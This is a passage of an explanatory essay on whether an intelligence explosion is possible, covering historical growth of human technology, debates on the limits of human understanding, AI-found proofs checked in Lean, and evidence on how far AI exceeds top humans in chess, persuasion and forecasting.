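Kremer's population estimates follow this pattern roughly. The early figures are little better than informed guesses.

| Period | World population (millions) | Average doubling time |
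|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 0.125 to 4 | About 200,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 to 170 | About 1,850 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 170 to 425 | About 1,100 years |
| 1500 to 1900 | 425 to 1,625 | About 200 years |
| 1900 to 1990 | 1,625 to 5,300 | About 50 years |

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is much smaller than Tasmania, had died out. The model predicts this order, but there are very few cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

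The equation cannot hold forever, because it makes the population infinite on a fixed date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to past populations, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Growth began to slow within about a decade of their forecast, as people in richer countries chose to have fewer children, and the world's population now grows by about 1 per cent a year. Growth had accelerated for thousands of years, and it stopped accelerating when better technology no longer produced more people, and so no longer produced more inventors in the same way.

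### How quickly individual technologies improve

Population is an indirect measure of techne, and a poor one for the last two centuries, when people became richer as well as more numerous. Christopher Magee and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, measured performance directly in 28 fields, using figures such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. Improvement ranged from about 3 per cent a year (doubling in about 23 years) for technologies such as electric motors to about 65 per cent a year (doubling in less than a year and a half) for optical communication.

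This spread is evidence against techne improving at a single speed. Shour (2009), in *A theory of intelligence*, proposed that a society solves all kinds of problems at the same average rate, which he estimated at 3.41 per cent per decade. That would mean a doubling every two centuries. Even the slowest of Magee's fields improved nearly ten times as fast.

Steady improvement has also required more and more work. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the percentage growth rate of a technology, or of the economy's productivity, by the amount of research behind it. They called the result research productivity:

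growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

The density of transistors on computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity across the United States economy halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort just as often to keep growth constant.

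Whether this counts as a decline depends partly on the unit. Bloom and colleagues treat every doubling as the same amount of progress, but the 21st doubling adds about a million times as many transistors to the same area of chip as the first. Measured by transistors added, each researcher now achieves far more than researchers did in the 1970s. Percentage growth is still the right measure for estimating how long the next doubling will take, and by that measure people kept up the pace only by recruiting more researchers. AI could supply that labour too, which is why models of AI progress use the same equation.

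### Fast by which clock?

Human techne has improved extremely fast compared with evolution. In the 22,000 years that one useful gene might need to spread, people went from stone tools to computers. Within a working life, progress is fast in some fields and barely noticeable in others. Over a 40-year career, a technology that improves by 3 per cent a year becomes about three times as good, while one that doubles every two years becomes about a million times as good.

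Most of human techne improves very little on the timescale of AI development. METR estimates that AI time horizons have been doubling every 89 days. In that time, a technology that improves by 3 per cent a year gets less than 1 per cent better, and one that improves by 65 per cent a year gets about 13 per cent better. Time horizons are an imperfect measure of ability, but even if they overstated AI's progress fourfold, AI would still be improving faster than the fastest of Magee's fields.

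AI also avoids some of the delays in cumulative culture. Raising and educating a new engineer takes about two decades, and the engineer then knows only part of what the previous generation knew. A trained model can be copied exactly, so the copying loss *α* in Henrich's equation would be zero. But building a better model has so far depended on chips, electricity and human researchers, so AI's rapid progress is a recent product of human techne.

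## Is there a limit to what people with tools can understand and solve?

Human technical capability has grown for thousands of years, but this doesn't show that it can grow forever. If some things will always be beyond human understanding, a machine without the same limits could permanently surpass people. If nothing is, people could eventually understand anything a superintelligence discovered, though it might take them a very long time. Philosophers have mostly argued about what people could do in principle. The question became practical for mathematicians in 2026, because AI systems produced proofs that computers could check but people couldn't follow.

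### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that there is no limit to what people can understand and solve. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that any mind could explain. He expects each explanation to raise new problems, so he doesn't predict that people will ever finish explaining everything.

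His argument relies on universal computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules. Some of these machines are universal: they can do the work of any other, if someone writes that machine's rules on the tape. Deutsch's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Thinking is a physical process, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process.
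2. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program, so people are universal too.
3. Universal computers differ from each other only in speed and memory.
4. People can get more speed and memory by using machines.
5. Given enough time and equipment, people could therefore understand whatever any other mind could.

The second step is close to the Church–Turing thesis, a principle about what a person can calculate by following rules. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives this thesis as the reason some experts think human-level intelligence is special. But the paper's version equates a person with a Turing machine only if the person has unlimited resources, and researchers still dispute whether the thesis is provable.

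The step from computing to understanding is weaker. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese. A clerk with enough time could likewise run a superintelligence's program on paper and write out its best theory without understanding it.

Deutsch accepts that universal computation isn't enough for understanding, since an ordinary laptop is a universal computer and doesn't understand anything. He thinks people also have a creative ability to invent explanations, and that a mind either has this ability in full or lacks it. But he says nobody yet knows how the ability works, which makes it hard to be confident that it doesn't come in degrees.

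Some problems are unsolvable for any mind. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. Yampolskiy points out that greater intelligence doesn't help with these problems, so they don't put people at a disadvantage to machines.

### Culture without a known end

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman compare humans with other animals to argue that human culture is open-ended. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) disputes the common view, which Vinding shares, that only humans build on what earlier generations achieved. Leafcutter ants, for example, grow fungus for food. A young queen starts a new colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, and over millions of years the ants' fungus has become genetically different from wild fungus.

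Morgan and Feldman think human culture is unusual because it can keep changing indefinitely. Animal traditions may improve for a while, but only within a limited range of variations. They hypothesize that people escape this limit because they can imagine long sequences of actions, with smaller goals inside larger ones. For example, someone making porridge knows that finding a pan is part of cooking, and that cooking is part of getting the children to school.

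Their claim is more modest than Deutsch's because it concerns the range of things human culture can produce, and a range can be endless and still leave things out. With the digits 0 to 9, we can write endlessly many whole numbers, but none of them is a half. People solved this by inventing a notation for fractions, which is the kind of step Deutsch has in mind. But they could do so only because they could think of a fraction. If there are ideas that no human can think of, we wouldn't notice that a notation for them was missing.

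### Mysteries and closed minds

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks there are probably ideas that humans can't understand. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he distinguishes "problems", which people can approach with concepts they understand fairly well, from "mysteries", which remain as obscure as when someone first raised them. He argues that children learn to speak quickly because their brains are ready for languages of a certain kind, and that the same built-in structure that makes some things easy to learn makes others impossible. Rats can learn many mazes, but Chomsky says they can't learn one in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers. He sees no reason why humans should be the only animal without such limits.

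The philosopher Colin McGinn defined this idea in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts would let it understand that property. The property may be ordinary, and another type of mind might understand it easily.

McGinn's example is the property of the brain that produces consciousness. When people look inward, they are aware of being conscious but don't observe the brain at work. When they study the brain, they find cells and electric currents, whose behavior they can explain without mentioning consciousness. McGinn concludes that neither introspection nor studying the brain can give people the concept that would connect the brain to consciousness, and that they have no other way to reach it.

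In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that even a general-purpose mind could have limits, though some writers had assumed that only a mind made of specialised parts would. He reasoned that a general-purpose mind must still start with some stock of concepts and some way of choosing between hypotheses. If its inborn structure restricts which concepts it can form, there will be thoughts it can't have. Fodor called this "epistemic boundedness".

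These arguments make it plausible that the brain has such limits, but they are a poor guide to where the limits are. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people would never discover the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to work it out from starlight, using the fact that each element absorbs particular colours. Comte knew that nobody could collect a sample from a star, but he hadn't foreseen the spectroscope.

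### Do tools remove the limits?

In *The end of science?*, Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis (2020) give a general reply based on people's use of tools. They accept that the unaided brain is limited, but scientists also have writing, instruments and colleagues. They argue that because scientists can combine these aids in new ways and invent others, a limit on the brain alone isn't a limit on what people can do.

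Boudry and his colleagues also distinguish having an accurate theory from grasping it intuitively. Nobody can picture a ten-dimensional space, but a student can calculate the distance between two points in it by squaring ten differences, adding them up and taking the square root. On this view, even if McGinn is right that any true theory of consciousness would feel baffling, he may be wrong that people could never find one. Boudry and his colleagues conclude that anyone who declares something a permanent mystery should show that no possible combination of tools would bring people closer to solving it.

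This demand is impossible to meet because nobody can list the tools of the future. Even if a mystery were real, its defenders couldn't prove it this way. Chomsky and McGinn may not have proved their case, but that doesn't prove the opposite.

Another possible answer, from Chomsky's *The Mysteries of Nature: How Deeply Hidden?* (2009), is that an accurate theory can leave the original mystery unsolved. Isaac Newton could calculate the effects of gravity but thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space. Later physicists didn't make this less strange. According to Chomsky, they stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

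Both sides can accept this history, because they want different things from science. Engineers can send a spacecraft to Saturn whether or not gravity makes intuitive sense to them. Boudry and his colleagues have the better argument about techne. Chomsky's point is about understanding, which people may lose while solving more and more problems.

### Three trillion years

Limited time restricts what people can solve, even if Deutsch is right about what they could do with unlimited time. At one step a second, a person would take about 3 trillion years to finish a task of 10²⁰ steps, more than 200 times the age of the universe. If 8 billion people shared the work and never had to wait for each other's results, it would still take about 400 years. A person and a computer are both universal in Turing's sense, but a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish in less than two minutes.

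Even a familiar puzzle can involve a task of this size. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so looking at each for one second would take about 1.4 trillion years. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki and three colleagues showed that 20 moves are always enough to solve the cube. They used the cube's symmetries to avoid most of the work, and the rest took about 35 years of processor time, spread over many computers.

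*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of what is distinctive about human thinking to practical limits of this kind. People have limited time, computing power and communication. Nobody gets as much as a million hours of experience, whereas the language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), about as many as a person could speak in 5,000 years without stopping. Each person also has only one brain, with a fixed amount of computing power, and can't copy what they know directly into someone else's head.

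Griffiths argues that people compensate by dividing problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube use about 50 moves, many more than necessary, but their methods fit into a short booklet. For instance, solvers complete one side before going on to the rest. The shortest solutions have no such structure for people to learn. Go experts have similarly struggled to understand the moves of AI programs, which may slightly improve the chance of winning much later in the game without serving any goal a human player would recognise.

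Morgan and Feldman argue that human culture is open-ended because people can imagine goals within goals, whereas Griffiths regards such goals as a way of coping with limited computing power. Both may be right, since a method that suits a small brain can still be very general. But a machine with more computing power has less need to break problems into human-sized steps, so people may find its solutions hard to follow even when they are correct.

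Cumulative culture partly offsets these limits for a community, but each member still has only one lifetime in which to learn the results.

### Solving, checking and understanding

Solving a problem means producing a correct answer, checking means establishing that the answer is correct, and understanding means seeing why it is correct, well enough to explain it and use the idea elsewhere. In school mathematics the same person usually does all three at once, but in research people often do one or two without the rest.

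Checking a solution can be far easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly needed "three years of Sundays" to find the factors. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in a few minutes.

Some proofs are also too long for people to check. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through more cases than anyone could check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a mathematician should be able to read a proof through and see that it works. Referees later spent years reviewing Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, but could not certify it as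 a whole, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

Even before AI was involved, some proofs had also become too long for one person to understand. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills tens of thousands of pages by many mathematicians. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no human had fully understood it. In November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI had translated the entire proof into a form that a computer could check. Axiom says this revealed 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor. Mathematicians had been right about the theorem, although none of them could have known that every step was sound.

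The usual language for such translations is Lean. A proof in Lean breaks the argument into steps so basic that a small program, the kernel, can test each one against fixed rules of logic. The kernel applies the same test whether a step came from a great mathematician or an unreliable AI model. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

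### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from a test on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful subscription service. If each family solved one problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of them, but this is only a rough estimate because a family can contain several results.

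People could check some of this work by reading it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error, and that it also revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the majority that no computer has checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes him and describes a mathematician who couldn't understand the manuscript about one of their favourite problems.

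A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean. In September OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof as its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team then found that the two didn't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who studied the paper may therefore have been trying to understand an argument that no computer had checked.

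### A proof nobody has read

The gap between checking a proof and understanding it was widest with the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. Reading it at one minute per line, eight hours every day, would take almost a century.

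People didn't have to read those lines to find out what they proved. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, ζ, and amounts to a single sentence:

If ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½.

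The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had vetted the Mathlib statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the Mathlib statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. People had to judge only one short statement and the definitions behind it, while machines checked the 17 million lines. This strongly supports Boudry and his colleagues, because people with the right tools verified a proof that none of them could have checked by reading it.

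Understanding has not kept up, and Alpöge himself doesn't yet follow all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. But the length of the code may exaggerate the difficulty. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as saying that the Lean "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and he suspects much of it is unnecessary. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in 49 pages. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that within weeks the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had reduced the argument to half a page.

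The mathematician Daniel Litt says people might fail to understand a proof because it is badly explained or because it is too complex to read in a lifetime. His remarks appear in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a summary of interviews from before Alpöge's announcement. A bad explanation is a temporary obstacle that AI might help remove. The physicist Adam Brown expects AI to become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them. Deutsch's view would gain a lot of support if people could learn the Riemann proof from AI explanations.

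Some theorems, however, have no proof short enough for anyone to read. Suppose a formula could take the length of any provable statement and give a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all of mathematics, so no such formula exists. For any fixed set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, some fairly short theorems therefore have only enormously long proofs. New axioms might shorten some of these proofs, but mathematicians would then need a reason to believe the axioms.

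Nobody knows how many interesting theorems are like this. The four-colour theorem might be one, since the mathematician Terence Tao says in the same interviews that it still has no conceptually clear proof, fifty years after it was first proved.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Even there, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems describes assessing ordinary research papers as laborious and error-prone, and Epoch AI picks problems whose solutions a computer can verify. No single sentence in Lean could state that a new drug is safe for patients or that a bridge will survive the next flood. People check such claims partly by testing and partly by understanding how the thing works, so if they stop understanding it, they have to rely on the tests.

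## How much room is there above the best human performance?

Machines already play chess far better than any human, and they persuade strangers by text better than trained debaters do. For many other tasks, including scientific research, nobody knows how far a machine could surpass the best people. This matters for an intelligence explosion because a machine can't go far beyond people at a task they already do almost as well as possible. Even if people can eventually understand anything, as Deutsch believes, a faster or more reliable thinker might do much better in the time available.

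### A measure with a maximum

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence for people, animals and machines in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is any situation in which an agent acts, observes what happens and receives rewards, such as a game of chess. The formula is

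Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every computable environment *μ*.

*V*(*π*, *μ*) is agent *π*'s expected total reward in environment *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits and weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛. An agent that earned 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 in them would score 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.625, and no agent could score more than 0.875, the sum of the weights. If we include every computable environment, the weights still add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. The true maximum is lower because some environments involve chance. If the reward depends on guessing the toss of a fair coin, even the best agent will be right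 only half the time.

A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the maximum score. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can do this, so real machines can only approach that score.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The disagreement affects what the maximum score means, because an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe gets about a millionth of the weight. A machine could therefore become enormously better at one complicated task and barely raise its score.

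Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond human level, from a "singularity", in which it becomes infinite in a finite time. A maximum intelligence score of 1 rules out a singularity, but it rules out an explosion only if people already score close to 1. Hutter doubts that they do, but says he can't exclude it.

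Hutter also shows how a change of scale can create an apparent singularity. Suppose a chess program's intelligence *I* rises steadily towards 1, the level of perfect play. If we measure it as 1 ÷ (1 − *I*) instead, a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 becomes a rise from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and the figure goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1. The program plays the same moves on either scale. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but he adds that a tiny advantage could still decide which of two competing machines survives.

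### Draughts and chess

Draughts has a known ceiling. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) proved that two perfect players always draw. The proof required examining about 10¹⁴ of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions.

Against strong opponents, the best human players were already close to that ceiling. When Tinsley played Chinook in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. A perfect player would have avoided the two losses and might have led Chinook into more mistakes, but it couldn't have forced a win.

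In chess, there is a lot of room above the best human performance. Stafford reports in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the best programs are now rated above 3,600, roughly 720 points higher than the human record. That gap gives a program odds of about 63 to 1, so the best human could expect the equivalent of three draws and 97 losses in a hundred games. This is a rough estimate, because programs mostly earn their ratings by playing each other.

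Nobody knows how far the programs are from perfect chess. A perfect player could in principle search every line of play to the end, but no existing computer could finish the search. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

### The physical limits of the brain

The best general reason to expect room above human performance is that the brain has physical limits that machines don't share. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists limits on cell count, energy, communication speed, signalling frequency, memory, reliability, and input and output speed. He takes several of these comparisons between brains and machines from Bostrom.

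| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling rate | At most some hundreds of times a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | At most some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second, using light |
| Size | About 10¹¹ neurons, which have to fit in a skull | Can fill a warehouse |
| Power | About 20 watts | Whatever its owners can supply |
| Upkeep | Tires in hours and declines over decades | Engineers can repair, edit and copy it |

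These differences would let engineers build a much larger thinking machine without its parts taking longer to coordinate. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain, and light travels 450 kilometres in that time.

Machines' components switch ten million times as fast as a brain's, but that doesn't show that machines could think ten million times as well. A brain's 10¹⁴ or more synapses work in parallel, and one processor cycle does very little. Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. On those estimates, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ a second has only 100 to 1,000 times the brain's raw power, and may use it less efficiently. Hutter also argues that speed and intelligence aren't the same. If two programs always give the same answers, it is unclear whether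 the faster one is more intelligent.

People can get around some of these limits with computers and organisations. Carlsmith replies that even groups with advanced technology still depend on human brains. A company can store a million reports, for instance, but its directors can read only a few before a meeting. His list makes it very likely that better thinkers than humans are possible. How much better they would do also depends on the task, since no amount of thinking helps to predict a fair coin.

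### The case that people are near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Columbia, 2025) that biology doesn't set the limit on human ability. They think the important thing is power, the ability to modify one's environment, which people have gained through technology. They go further than Jebari and Lundborg by counting AI among people's tools, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using it.

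This comparison makes it too easy for people to match AI systems, because anyone who copies a system's answer does as well as the system, even if they contribute nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes fun of the argument by applying it to size: a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train alone, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

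Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where speed gives machines a huge advantage. In many other tasks, they expect most of the remaining error to be "irreducible error", which comes from chance and which nobody can remove. In the slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan describes other limits that extra computing might not remove. He calls the limits on writing intrinsic, and those on medical research limits of knowledge.

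Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions:

- **Forecasting:** AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They mean this "particularly" for teams and "especially" for people with simple automated tools.
- **Persuasion:** They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

They admit that the predictions need care, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience when persuading or poor judgement of probabilities. A small AI lead might therefore not count as "meaningfully" better. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the predictions as already wrong or soon to be.

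### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Participants then had a text conversation with an AI system or a person who tried to increase their agreement, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

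AI did better than every group of human persuaders, including online workers, the top tenth of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters did worse than AI even though they chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift compared with the control group | AI's lead |
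|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top tenth of the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could easily have been chance.

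Speed explains most of AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the team made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

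These results partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI doesn't seem to be more persuasive than experts when it has to write as little and as slowly as they do. But they count against the claim that speed is irrelevant in most areas, because AI could persuade participants by giving them more information than a person could type in the same time. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites other work in which AI outdid political consultants and people paid to persuade.

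In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

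None of these results meets the exact terms of the prediction. You lose nothing by changing your answer about a policy, and giving up to £1 to a charity isn't clearly against your interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had raised the objection about donations before these results, when they criticised a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus. They pointed out that people often donate voluntarily. The debaters and canvassers also worked alone, without software to help them write during the conversation. But the experiments do show that even the best of these human persuaders were well below the limit for short text conversations with strangers.

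### How much of the future is predictable?

Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is due to chance, and the second is the forecaster's error. If an event has a 70 per cent probability, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21, and someone who says 60 per cent averages 0.22.

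However, the part that looks like chance can shrink as a forecaster learns more. Suppose half of a set of events each have a 90 per cent probability and the other half 50 per cent. Someone who can't tell them apart does best by always saying 70 per cent, and averages 0.21. Someone who can tell them apart averages 0.17. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues. "Superforecasters", the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments, predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. Much of what ordinary forecasters might have blamed on chance was therefore predictable.

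In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander estimates how much better forecasters could get. He uses the Brier score, on which perfect foresight scores zero and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Professional forecasters score about 0.12 on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, most of them geopolitical. Nobody knows how much of that 0.12 comes from chance. Alexander thinks further gains are possible but doesn't expect miracles. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting, because many of the things we want to predict are chaotic.

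A slight advantage can still be valuable. Suppose a market prices a series of independent events at 50 per cent, but a forecaster knows that each has a probability of 55 per cent. Her average Brier score is only 0.0025 better than the market's. If she bets a tenth of her money on each event at even odds, she will typically have about 150 times as much after 1,000 bets. In practice, her bets would soon move the prices and shrink her advantage.

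### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning program in less than 150 hours.

AI had improved quickly in these tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have come 37th out of 551 in the summer 2025 cup. But the best specialised programs do better than standard bots, so part of the difference between 37th and first comes from comparing different kinds of program.

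The cup doesn't meet the terms of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction either. Its questions covered oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak as well as politics. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and a ranking doesn't show how large the winner's lead was. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such wins to exhibition results, although its author works with an AI forecasting company and might be expected to rate them more highly.

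A separate analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July found that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, were unlike the new geopolitical problems that decision-makers need help with. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is relevant to a prediction about geopolitics.

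Even on suitable questions, AI and people could score equally because chance limits them both, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, or because AI is passing people on its way to much better performance. A growing AI lead over teams of trained forecasters with simple tools would show that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong, while a long period near the superforecasters' level would support them.

AI may have more room to improve on questions about the effects of a decision, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that experts still thought AI was worse than the top superforecasters at these questions. AI forecasts over several years are also largely untested, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

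### Room by type of task

We can be sure there is room above the best human performance only where something has already exceeded it. Machines have done so in chess, Go and long calculations, and now in short text conversations about policy. In all of these, they benefit from processing or producing far more than a person can in the same time.

There is little room to improve on the best human performance in draughts, none in noughts and crosses, and very little in predicting a match between well-matched teams. Suppose the favourite has a 60 per cent chance of winning and there is nothing more to learn about the match. A perfect forecaster would have an average Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent would average 0.25, so even a superintelligence could improve on that rule by only 0.01.

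Nobody knows how much room there is above the best human performance on most of the tasks that matter to an intelligence explosion. In medical research, a better thinker might find new treatments in existing data, or might have to wait for new trials. AI research has no equivalent of the draughts proof or of a chess program rated far above every human, so nobody knows how much better a model the best possible researcher could have built with last year's chips than the actual researchers did.

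## If ability lies in tools and institutions, can a machine improve itself?

A machine could improve itself even if most ability lies in tools and institutions, provided it could use enough of them. Dependence on them is better evidence that parts of an intelligence explosion would be slow than that the explosion is impossible, which is what some critics think.

### Civilisation as the inventor

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet accepted that people may one day build AI more intelligent than any one of them. But he argued that this would be the work of civilisation, meaning billions of people over thousands of years, with their books, computers and mathematics. In his view, an AI would be one more member of that civilisation and, like a single person, could not design its own successor alone.

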